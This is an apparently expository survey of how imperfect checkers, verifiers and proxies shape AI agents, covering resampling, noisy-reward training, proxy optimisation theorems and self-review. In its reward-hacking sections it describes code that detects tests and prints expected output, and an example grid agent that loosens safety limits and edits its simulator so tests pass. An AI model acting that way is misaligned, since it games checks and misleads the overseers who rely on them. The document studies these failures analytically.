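Iyengar's newer analysis covers seven benchmarks and six kinds of checker, using samples that other researchers had released. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98 per cent of competition mathematics problems, but the share solved by choosing its most common answer levelled off near 43 per cent. Most of the models in both studies are old, but the formula also applies to newer ones, with different values of p and f.

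Iyengar finds that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the checker, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5 per cent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o on HumanEval, presumably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong, because weaker models write more wrong programs to begin with. If all correct programs pass, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time with f at 31 per cent has 97 per cent of its accepted programs correct, while one that is right 10 per cent of the time with f at 1.5 per cent has 88 per cent correct. Because f changes with the model, anyone who upgrades the agent needs to measure it again.

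### When attempts or checks share their errors

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so resampling works less well than the formula predicts.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using figures they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy. The agent succeeds on 87 per cent of attempts at easy tasks and 13 per cent at hard ones, and the checker accepts all correct work and a quarter of wrong work. Programs accepted at the first attempt are right 84 per cent of the time. The tasks that need a second attempt are mostly hard, so programs accepted then are right only 58 per cent of the time, falling to 42 per cent at the third attempt. If the agent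 keeps trying until a program passes for every task, overall accuracy is 72 per cent. Accuracy falls because the agent submits answers to more of the tasks it is unlikely to get right, although for any single task an accepted program is equally likely to be right at every attempt.

Extra attempts also help less when problems vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct answer to 96 per cent of them. The real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than it would have if the models' failures were independent, because the two mostly failed on the same problems.

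Checkers can also share errors, which makes adding a second one less useful. If the owner adds a second checker with the same t and f but independent errors, the share of accepted fixes that are correct on the harder job rises from 16 to 65 per cent. If the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, the share stays at 16 per cent. Iyengar tested this with eight language models acting as judges of mathematics answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with the majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges hardly changed the results. It raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls improved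 the results by 4.8 percentage points when the agent had 64 attempts.

Iyengar shows that, with many attempts, extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Asking more judges can therefore do harm, depending on how many wrong answers fool most of them.

A checker that gives a graded score can sometimes exceed the ceiling, because the agent can submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of any that passes. The result then depends on how often the highest-scoring candidates are correct. On the mathematics problems, a score that combined many weak checkers selected correct answers 86 to 93 per cent of the time, against about 81 per cent with the judges. On GPQA, the same method selected correct answers about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than one call to a single judge. Graded scores can also become more misleading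 as selection for high scores gets stronger.

Filtering can even reduce success when the agent has only one attempt. In that setting, a model that judged patches lowered the share of issues resolved on a benchmark of real software issues from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it rejected some correct patches and nothing replaced them. Iyengar recommends measuring the agent and the checker on a small set of tasks with known answers and using the results to plan. In his tests, the best version of this method came within a percentage point of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

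### Training on the checker's verdicts

Training changes p, whereas filtering leaves the agent unchanged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a task, a checker scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose the checker accepts each correct answer with probability t and each wrong answer with probability f. Correct answers score t on average and wrong answers score f. The overall average lies between the two, so correct answers become more likely whenever t is greater than f.

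Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, a common training method that compares attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, with b as the share of answers that are wrong:

rate of change of b = −η × (t − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except t − f is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If t exceeds f, wrong answers die out. If f exceeds t, they take over, and if the two are equal, training drifts. Above zero, the checker's mistakes change only the speed, and a gap of 0.5 makes training take roughly twice as long as a perfect checker would. Rad and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Its accuracy rose or fell on either side of the predicted boundary.

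The shop's checker, with t at 0.95 and f at 0.10, leaves 84 per cent of accepted fixes wrong on the harder job, yet in this model it is good enough to train the agent until it almost never makes a mistake. This is because training averages over many verdicts, while filtering relies on each one. Training needs some correct answers to reinforce, so it cannot start if p is zero. Developers can also adjust for known error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections and report that both improve training under artificial and real checker errors.

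The generous result assumes that all wrong answers pass equally often. In practice, a checker may reject most wrong answers but always accept one kind, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. These answers score 1.00, compared with 0.95 for correct work, however rare they are at the start and however low the average f is.

Suppose, in a simple model of selection, that 20 per cent of an agent's answers are correct, 0.8 per cent exploit the flaw, and the checker rejects all the rest. The false acceptance rate is then 1 per cent, far lower than in the earlier examples. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. After one round, 96 per cent of answers are correct. But the exploit's share grows by about 5 per cent per round relative to that of correct answers, so it reaches half of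 all answers after 63 rounds and 96 per cent after 126. The false acceptance rate rises from 1 to 100 per cent in the first round, because the only wrong answers left are exploits. Somebody who measured the rate only at the start would miss this change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. They knew the correct answers, so they could add specific mistakes to a perfect checker and track true accuracy throughout.

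| Mistake added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

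False rejections did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. The near-miss rule did more harm. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts earned the same reward and the models had nothing left to learn from. In Rad and colleagues' terms, f had risen to match t.

The two keywords had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model could put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise sensible calculation. To work in "python", it began writing code and making up the output instead of doing the arithmetic it had been able to do. Collapse could happen even when the initial false acceptance rate was very low. In one comparison, a pattern that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the truth caused a collapse, while the symmetric pattern, which accepted more wrong answers overall, caused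 only a plateau. These experiments show that an average error rate cannot rule out a collapse, but they don't show how often real checkers cause one, because the task is narrow and the flaws are artificial.

Training changes the mix of wrong answers, so it may be better to judge a checker by its performance on the kind it handles worst than by its average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, choose checkers this way for an agent that revises its own answers. They damage good answers in one respect at a time, such as by adding an unsupported claim, and keep the checker whose lowest score across the types of damage is highest. They prove that this maximises the worst-case success rate over all mixtures of the tested types, but the proof does not cover untested flaws. The revision step accounted for most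 of their agent's improvement.

### Gates that accept changes to the agent itself

Some agents propose changes to their own code, prompts or weights, and an automatic gate decides which changes to keep. The acceptance formula also applies to this gate. If one proposed change in fifty is a real improvement and the gate has the same error rates as the shop's checker, 84 per cent of the accepted changes are not improvements. Two papers from October 2026 are about what such a gate could guarantee in principle.

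*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it never rejects one. The paper proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both if it has to work for every possible program and the true score depends on what a program does with no time limit.

The proof builds a candidate that the gate misjudges. Suppose the current agent scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate gives a wrong answer and scores 0. If the gate rejects it, the candidate gives the right answer and scores 1, so the gate is wrong either way. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.

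Several ways around the result fail. Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible for a gate to find even one improvement in a list of proposals if it must work for every way of generating them. A randomised gate that may err up to a third of the time fails because a deterministic program could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

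Either guarantee is easy to get without the other. For example, a gate that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if there is a formal proof that it is an improvement, but this gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that ordinary gates make many mistakes. A gate that wrongly accepts one change in a million would still count as unsound. Moser and colleagues say that the mathematical tools are classical and that the result for single changes is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs can decide about other programs.

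A guarantee is possible again if the gate can calculate in advance a maximum running time for each candidate, a maximum number of proposals and a maximum time for generating each one. It can then run every candidate to the time limit and return one that scores better, if there is one. The self-referential trick fails because a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, which is a proxy for the true score.

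Moser and colleagues show that this proxy can rise while the true score falls. An agent might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update then makes one of these solutions fast enough and breaks another. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This is a more practical worry than the impossibility proof because it can happen without anyone designing a candidate to fool the gate. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss.

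Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, asks whether an agent that scores better after an update can do anything new, or is only faster at finding solutions that its checker would always have accepted. Lu proves that if the updated system submits only the kinds of work that the old rules allowed, and accepts nothing that the old checker would have refused, then the old system could already complete all the same tasks under some permitted setting. The system can complete new tasks only if the rules or the checker change.

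He demonstrates this with a program that repairs small logic circuits with eight inputs and seven gates. If the program may change every gate, the circuits can compute 2,187 different functions. Trying repairs blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the attempt failed, the average fell to about 10, but the set of reachable functions stayed the same. If the program may change only the bottom four gates, just 81 functions are reachable, and more feedback doesn't increase that number. The example uses a perfect checker and no language model, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure real agents.

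Repeating a check has a similar limit. Lu proves that a majority vote over independent runs of a randomised checker makes its verdicts more reliable without changing which work it accepts in the long run. The proof assumes that the checker accepts each item either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third. Repeated agreement cannot establish that the more frequent verdict is right, so that has to be assumed separately. Lu also notes that judges with correlated errors do not meet the independence condition.

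Choosing a new version of an agent by its test score needs a separate guarantee. Lu's sufficient conditions include fresh tests that compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, a limit on the chance of a wrong choice across all updates, and an allowance for the difference between test results and performance in use. That allowance needs its own justification, because the tests don't measure this difference.

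## Why optimising an incomplete measure lowers what it leaves out

Suppose an agent has 10 hours a week to work on the shop's checkout. It spends *a* hours making the checkout faster and *b* hours on fraud checks. The true value of the week's work is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour on a job therefore adds less than the hour before, and neglecting either job completely is ruinous. The manager measures only speed, so the proxy rises with *a* and does not depend on *b*. The agent starts with 2 hours on speed, 5 on fraud checks and 3 unused, then does whatever raises the proxy.

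| Hours on speed (*a*) | Hours on fraud checks (*b*) | Unused hours | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

The proxy rises from each row to the next, but true value rises with it only until the spare hours run out. Until then, a manager who checked true value every week would find that the proxy tracked it perfectly, and one who inspected the fraud checks would find nothing wrong, because *b* has not changed. After that, every extra hour on speed has to come from fraud checks. The first loss is still easy to miss. Moving one hour lowers true value by only 0.04, because at five hours each, a little more time adds the same value to either job. Moving the last 0.9 hours lowers it by 2.21. A proxy's good record is evidence only about the range the agent has already tried, and optimisation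 takes the agent out of that range.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility strictly increases with each one. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the others. The robot then moves through possible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

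Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. If one were higher, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a measured one, so it would not have settled.

That might still be a good state. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is not. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the states that the available resources allow and that have utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world either requires too many resources or brings utility below *u*. This condition holds if and only if the following is guaranteed. For any incomplete proxy, any attribute it ignores and any *u*, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below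 if that attribute's lower bound is low enough. The usual reason the condition holds is diminishing returns. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but measure only two of them. Whichever two they choose, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

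### How much depends on the assumptions

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, roughly paraphrased the result as saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Whether such a region exists depends on the lower bounds. Suppose the shop's contract with the payment company requires at least two hours of fraud checks a week. The agent then stops at 8 and 2, where true value is 2.77, up from 2.30 at the start. If the contract requires only one hour, the agent stops at 9 and 1, which leaves the shop slightly worse off than at the start.

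The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection with a similar example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming). Neth argues that the second theorem's condition is too weak in one way, because it shows only that optimisation *would* be harmful if the bounds were low, and too strong in another, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. Yet a floor need not change how states rank. If the shop's value *v* is rescaled to 1/(1 + e^−*v*), which always lies between 0 and 1, the start, the peak and the last row of the table become 0.91, 0.96 and 0.50, but the agent does the same harm as before.

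Neth therefore proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute that the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimising the proxy makes things worse than they are now. The shop meets the condition if the minimum is one hour of fraud checks, but not if it is two. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so nobody has to put a number on how bad things can get. Neth also describes a weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, under which the best possible state keeps some ignored attribute above its minimum. The proxy's optimum then cannot be the best state, though it may still be better than the present one, as it is for the shop when the minimum is two hours.

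The theorems also assume that all attributes draw on shared resources. If speed and fraud checks had separate budgets, the agent would gain nothing by cutting fraud checks. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) makes the same kind of assumption about employees. In its model, how burdensome the work is depends only on a worker's total effort across all tasks, so better pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. A fixed wage, which rewards no measured result, can then be the best contract.

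These results also assume that optimisation continues to the end. None of them establishes how fast it proceeds, so they cannot show when, or whether, a given agent will do harm. If the shop's agent happened to stop at five hours each, it would have reached the best possible state by following an incomplete proxy.

### When the measure rewards the wrong mix of work

A proxy can waste effort even when tasks do not compete for resources. The economist George Baker developed a model of this. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and their risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out a simple version of the model that isolates the distortion.

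A worker puts in two kinds of effort, x₁ and x₂. Leaving out noise, the worker's true contribution is f₁x₁ + f₂x₂, but the employer can measure only g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ and pays a bonus of *k* for each measured unit. The worker dislikes the effort as much as losing ½x₁² + ½x₂² in pay, and so does best by choosing x₁ = kg₁ and x₂ = kg₂. A bigger bonus therefore makes the worker try harder at both, but the mix depends only on g₁ and g₂.

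The total gain is the contribution minus the cost of the effort. Treat f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) as arrows with lengths |f| and |g| and an angle θ between them. The best bonus is:

k = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

With this bonus, the total gain is ½|f|²cos²θ. A perfectly aligned measure would give ½|f|², so the employer and worker together can obtain at most cos²θ of the possible gain. When both kinds of effort matter equally and the measure records only the first, θ is 45 degrees and half the possible gain is lost. If they matter equally and the measure records both, but gives the second a third of the weight of the first, the employer and worker can obtain 80 per cent. At 90 degrees the measure is useless and the best bonus is zero.

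Raising the bonus past its best level also lowers the total gain, which reaches zero at twice that level. If the angle is below 90 degrees, though, the true contribution keeps rising with the bonus, and the loss consists of effort spent on the wrong things. The contribution falls only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, which means that the measure mostly rewards harmful actions. Gibbons cites Sears, which paid mechanics according to the profits from the car repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

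The correlation between a measure and the outcome, which people often look at when they choose a proxy, can be high even when the angle is large. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price. They may be highly correlated, largely because both rise and fall with the business cycle, which the division's manager cannot influence. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid for earnings will neglect the long run.

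### Selecting by a noisy score

Random error can also make a measure overstate the value of what it selects. Suppose an agent produces several candidate solutions and submits the one with the highest score. The candidates' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The winner usually has both a high true value and a positive error, and on average its true value is half its score. With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true value averages 1.77. Selecting with an error-free score would raise the average true value to 2.51. Selecting on the noisy score still helps, and the winner's average true value always rises as more candidates are added.

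A rare large error changes this. Suppose a bug also gives one candidate in a thousand the maximum score, whatever its true value, and the agent picks at random among ties.

| Candidates | Average true value of the winner, ordinary errors only | Average true value with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

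With ten candidates the bug hardly matters, and a test with so few would probably miss it. With ten thousand, some candidate almost certainly triggers it, and the one the agent selects is no better on average than its first attempt. So the frequency of extreme errors matters more than their average size, as it does with pass-or-fail checkers. The selected candidate is average here because triggering the bug has nothing to do with quality. It would be worse than average if the candidates that trigger the bug were also worse than the rest, for example because they skipped part of the work.

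### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Testing how far this can go would require human judgements at every stage, which are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, the proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for the answers.

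They used two methods, choosing the best of *n* answers and reinforcement learning. They measured optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from the original model. For the best of *n* answers the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.9 for 10,000. The change in gold score fitted these formulas:

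- best of *n*: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Each proxy and method has its own estimated α and β. Roughly, α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more labelled data gave better results. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

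The curves are of limited use now because the models are old, the fitted numbers belong to one set-up, and the gold standard was itself a model that missed some things. Later work has mostly added to what is known about where the decline occurs and what reduces it. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) greatly reduced the decline by training several reward models and optimising cautiously where they disagreed. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. Similarly, Neth points out that a set of proxies still misses any attribute that none of them measures.

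### When two rewards cannot come apart

The safest proxy would never move in the opposite direction to the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards has the same expected value for every policy.

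The reason is geometric and close to Baker's. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Suppose the true reward gives two kinds of result a weight of 1 each, while the proxy gives the first a weight of 1 and the second 0.9. An agent that gains 1 unit of the first and gives up 1.05 units of the second raises the proxy by 0.055 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. Some trade like this exists whenever the two sets of weights differ in direction, even slightly, and an agent that can randomise can make arbitrarily small trades.

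This result shows only that an agent could raise the proxy by switching to a worse policy. The agent may have no reason to make that switch, and the policy with the highest proxy score may still be excellent. The result also depends on the range of policies available. If an agent has to choose from a short fixed list, such as three releases of the checkout, an incomplete proxy can be unhackable, since it only has to avoid contradicting the true ranking of those three.

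But a small difference between the proxy and the true reward can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the large reward for each step in the intermediate state. If the large reward is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, the agent averages about 0.1 per step by pursuing the goal and 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state, so it stays there and never reaches the goal.

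### Very capable agents

The bad trades matter more if the agent is good at finding them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent for its objective to be safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome regardless of how the agent reached it.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without knowing anything about its environment or about what people want, such as an untrained robot that falls over, is useless but harmless. An agent that knows its environment thoroughly but pursues an arbitrary goal is dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to suit that goal. They assume that the second agent does much worse, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold *T* between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy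 must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

Here *q* is the expected true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest of these probabilities. The bracket grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

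Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them, which would be hopeless. These figures are illustrative, and whether the task is feasible depends heavily on them. With *T* = 0.5, *q* = 0.001 and *p* = one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easily feasible. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte with the same *T*, *q* would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

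The theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with equal rewards. They argue that the bound stays large, but they assume that the outcomes in each group are either all reachable or all unreachable. An agent that cannot produce one version of a working power grid can often produce another, and in that case the bound could be much lower. The argument explains precisely how competence could make a bad objective dangerous, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely that is.

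The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

A further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless, ignorant one, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not specify that level, so a designer would still need some evidence of the outcome to find it.

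### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In the simplest case, optimising a proxy is safe because it ranks every option the agent can reach in the same order as the outcome does. People can check this directly when there are only a few fixed options. They can't list in advance all the options open to an agent that writes its own code or plans, so safety then has to come from limits on what the agent may change.

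An incomplete proxy is safe to optimise if the agent cannot reduce anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the ignored attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. For example, if the shop's agent must keep five hours of fraud checks, it raises *a* from 2 to 5 and stops at the best possible state. A floor at an acceptable level, such as the two-hour minimum, gives a weaker guarantee. But someone has to know which attributes to protect and notice when they change.

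The other option is to change the proxy as the work proceeds. At 2 and 5 hours, an extra hour is worth more on speed, so the manager should measure speed. Once *a* exceeds *b*, the manager should switch to fraud checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching to whatever matters most at the margin guarantees improvement until the candidates for the proxy matter equally. The guarantee requires that the agent move slowly compared with the reviews, and that it never destroy an ignored attribute without putting the freed resources to use. Without the second condition, the manager can guarantee only zero improvement, by switching the agent off at once. If the manager can also hold every attribute outside the proxy fixed, and always includes both the most and the least valuable attribute at the margin in the proxy, the process converges on the best possible state.

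Neth objects that anyone who could measure the marginal value of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. He suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better one. This less demanding rule requires knowing only whether the outcome is getting better or worse. Even that may be hard to see if the effects come late, and a decline may have another cause, such as a recession that hits just after the shop makes a good change.

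Where none of these conditions holds, an agent can use Neth's notion of *proxy loss* to decide whether to pay for better evidence. Proxy loss is the true value of the best possible state minus the true value of the state the proxy leads to. For the shop with a one-hour minimum, it is 3.22 − 2.20, or about 1.02. The owner should pay to measure and optimise the true value if doing so would cost less than that.

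## Agents that judge their own work

The easiest alternative to measuring the true outcome is to ask the agent whether its work is good. Before reporting success, the checkout agent could reread its new function. It might notice something it had missed, such as a discount that splits into fractions of a penny. But rereading would give it no new information, so it could not learn this way that the payment company refuses fractions of a penny.

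### Reading the work again

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model answers a question, criticises its own answer and revises it, without tools, reference answers or comments from anyone else. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that cast doubt on encouraging early reports. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and argued that studies often overstated the benefits by using impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. Some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. For example, an experimenter might use the answer key to stop a model from revising answers that are already right. The review can then only help, but nobody has that key when the model is in use.

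An agent that reviews its answers without an answer key can lower its accuracy, because it may change right answers to wrong ones as well as correct its mistakes. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so review raises its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. For an agent that is right half the time, the first rate only has to be higher than the second.

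Stav and colleagues measured both rates for five models from 2025 and 2026. The gains were clearest on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires testing each condition. All five models did better after a review. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 61 to 83 per cent correct and Mistral Large from 35 to 65 per cent, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 per cent of the problems.

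Results were mixed on questions that gave the models less to check their answers against. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75 per cent of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 per cent. Only 35 per cent of its first answers were right, so it lost more than a third of them. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the same model first answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly. It then changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5 per cent of the questions and wrong answers to right ones on 11 per cent, which looks more like answering again than finding mistakes. In a word-association game, it changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and its score fell.

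Two other models rated how easily an answer to each type of BBEH question could be checked. The average gain from review was higher for the types rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This fits the idea that review helps by using information already in the question. But Stav and colleagues did not compare review with other uses of the same computing time, such as several independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from thinking for longer. The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, gained less on most tasks, possibly because it already checks its work while reasoning towards a first answer.

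An agent that rereads its work may also improve the wrong thing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a study of literary translation with nine language models. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. They also report that almost all new systems tie self-criticism to some outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

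### Ten rounds of self-criticism

The survey also cites an experiment from *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), in which repeated self-criticism faded until a single verification step revived it. Chen and colleagues take this to show that a loop needs outside verification to make progress, but the experiment's measurements support a narrower conclusion.

DeVilling asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to improve their own answers ten times in a row, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at the third step, such as a calculation or a factual check. The main measure was how much of the text changed from one version to the next. The amount of change fell by 55 per cent between the first two steps and the sixth and seventh in sequences without a check, and rose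 by 28 per cent just after the check in sequences that had one.

These percentages measure editing, not accuracy. A model should also stop changing an answer once it is right, and a new fact will naturally lead it to change its text. The instructions told the models not to add new information except at the checking step, which would have discouraged large changes elsewhere. More relevantly, DeVilling reports that accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly without the check, but he gives no figures for this or to show that the check improved accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence that small models from 2024 gained little from repeated rereading, and it doesn't establish that one verification step fixes the problem.

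### Tests written by the agent

An agent that runs tests can observe what its code does, which it cannot do by rereading the code. But if the agent also writes the tests, it chooses what to observe. Guo and colleagues, whose total variation bound limits any judgement an agent makes of its own work, studied this by having seven language models write programs that play Atari games.

Each run began with a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. At the end, Guo and colleagues measured the program's true performance over 30 complete games that the model never saw. They had changed how these games behaved, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Part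 of any gap between the two scores therefore comes from conditions the model could have tested only by guessing that they might occur.

All 35 pairings of seven models with five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of these were on Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21, so they were only slightly worse than random. GPT-5.5's tests gave its Pong program a perfect 1.00, but the program lost every point. Its tests also gave 1.00 to a program that scored nothing on Seaquest, where random play scores 68.

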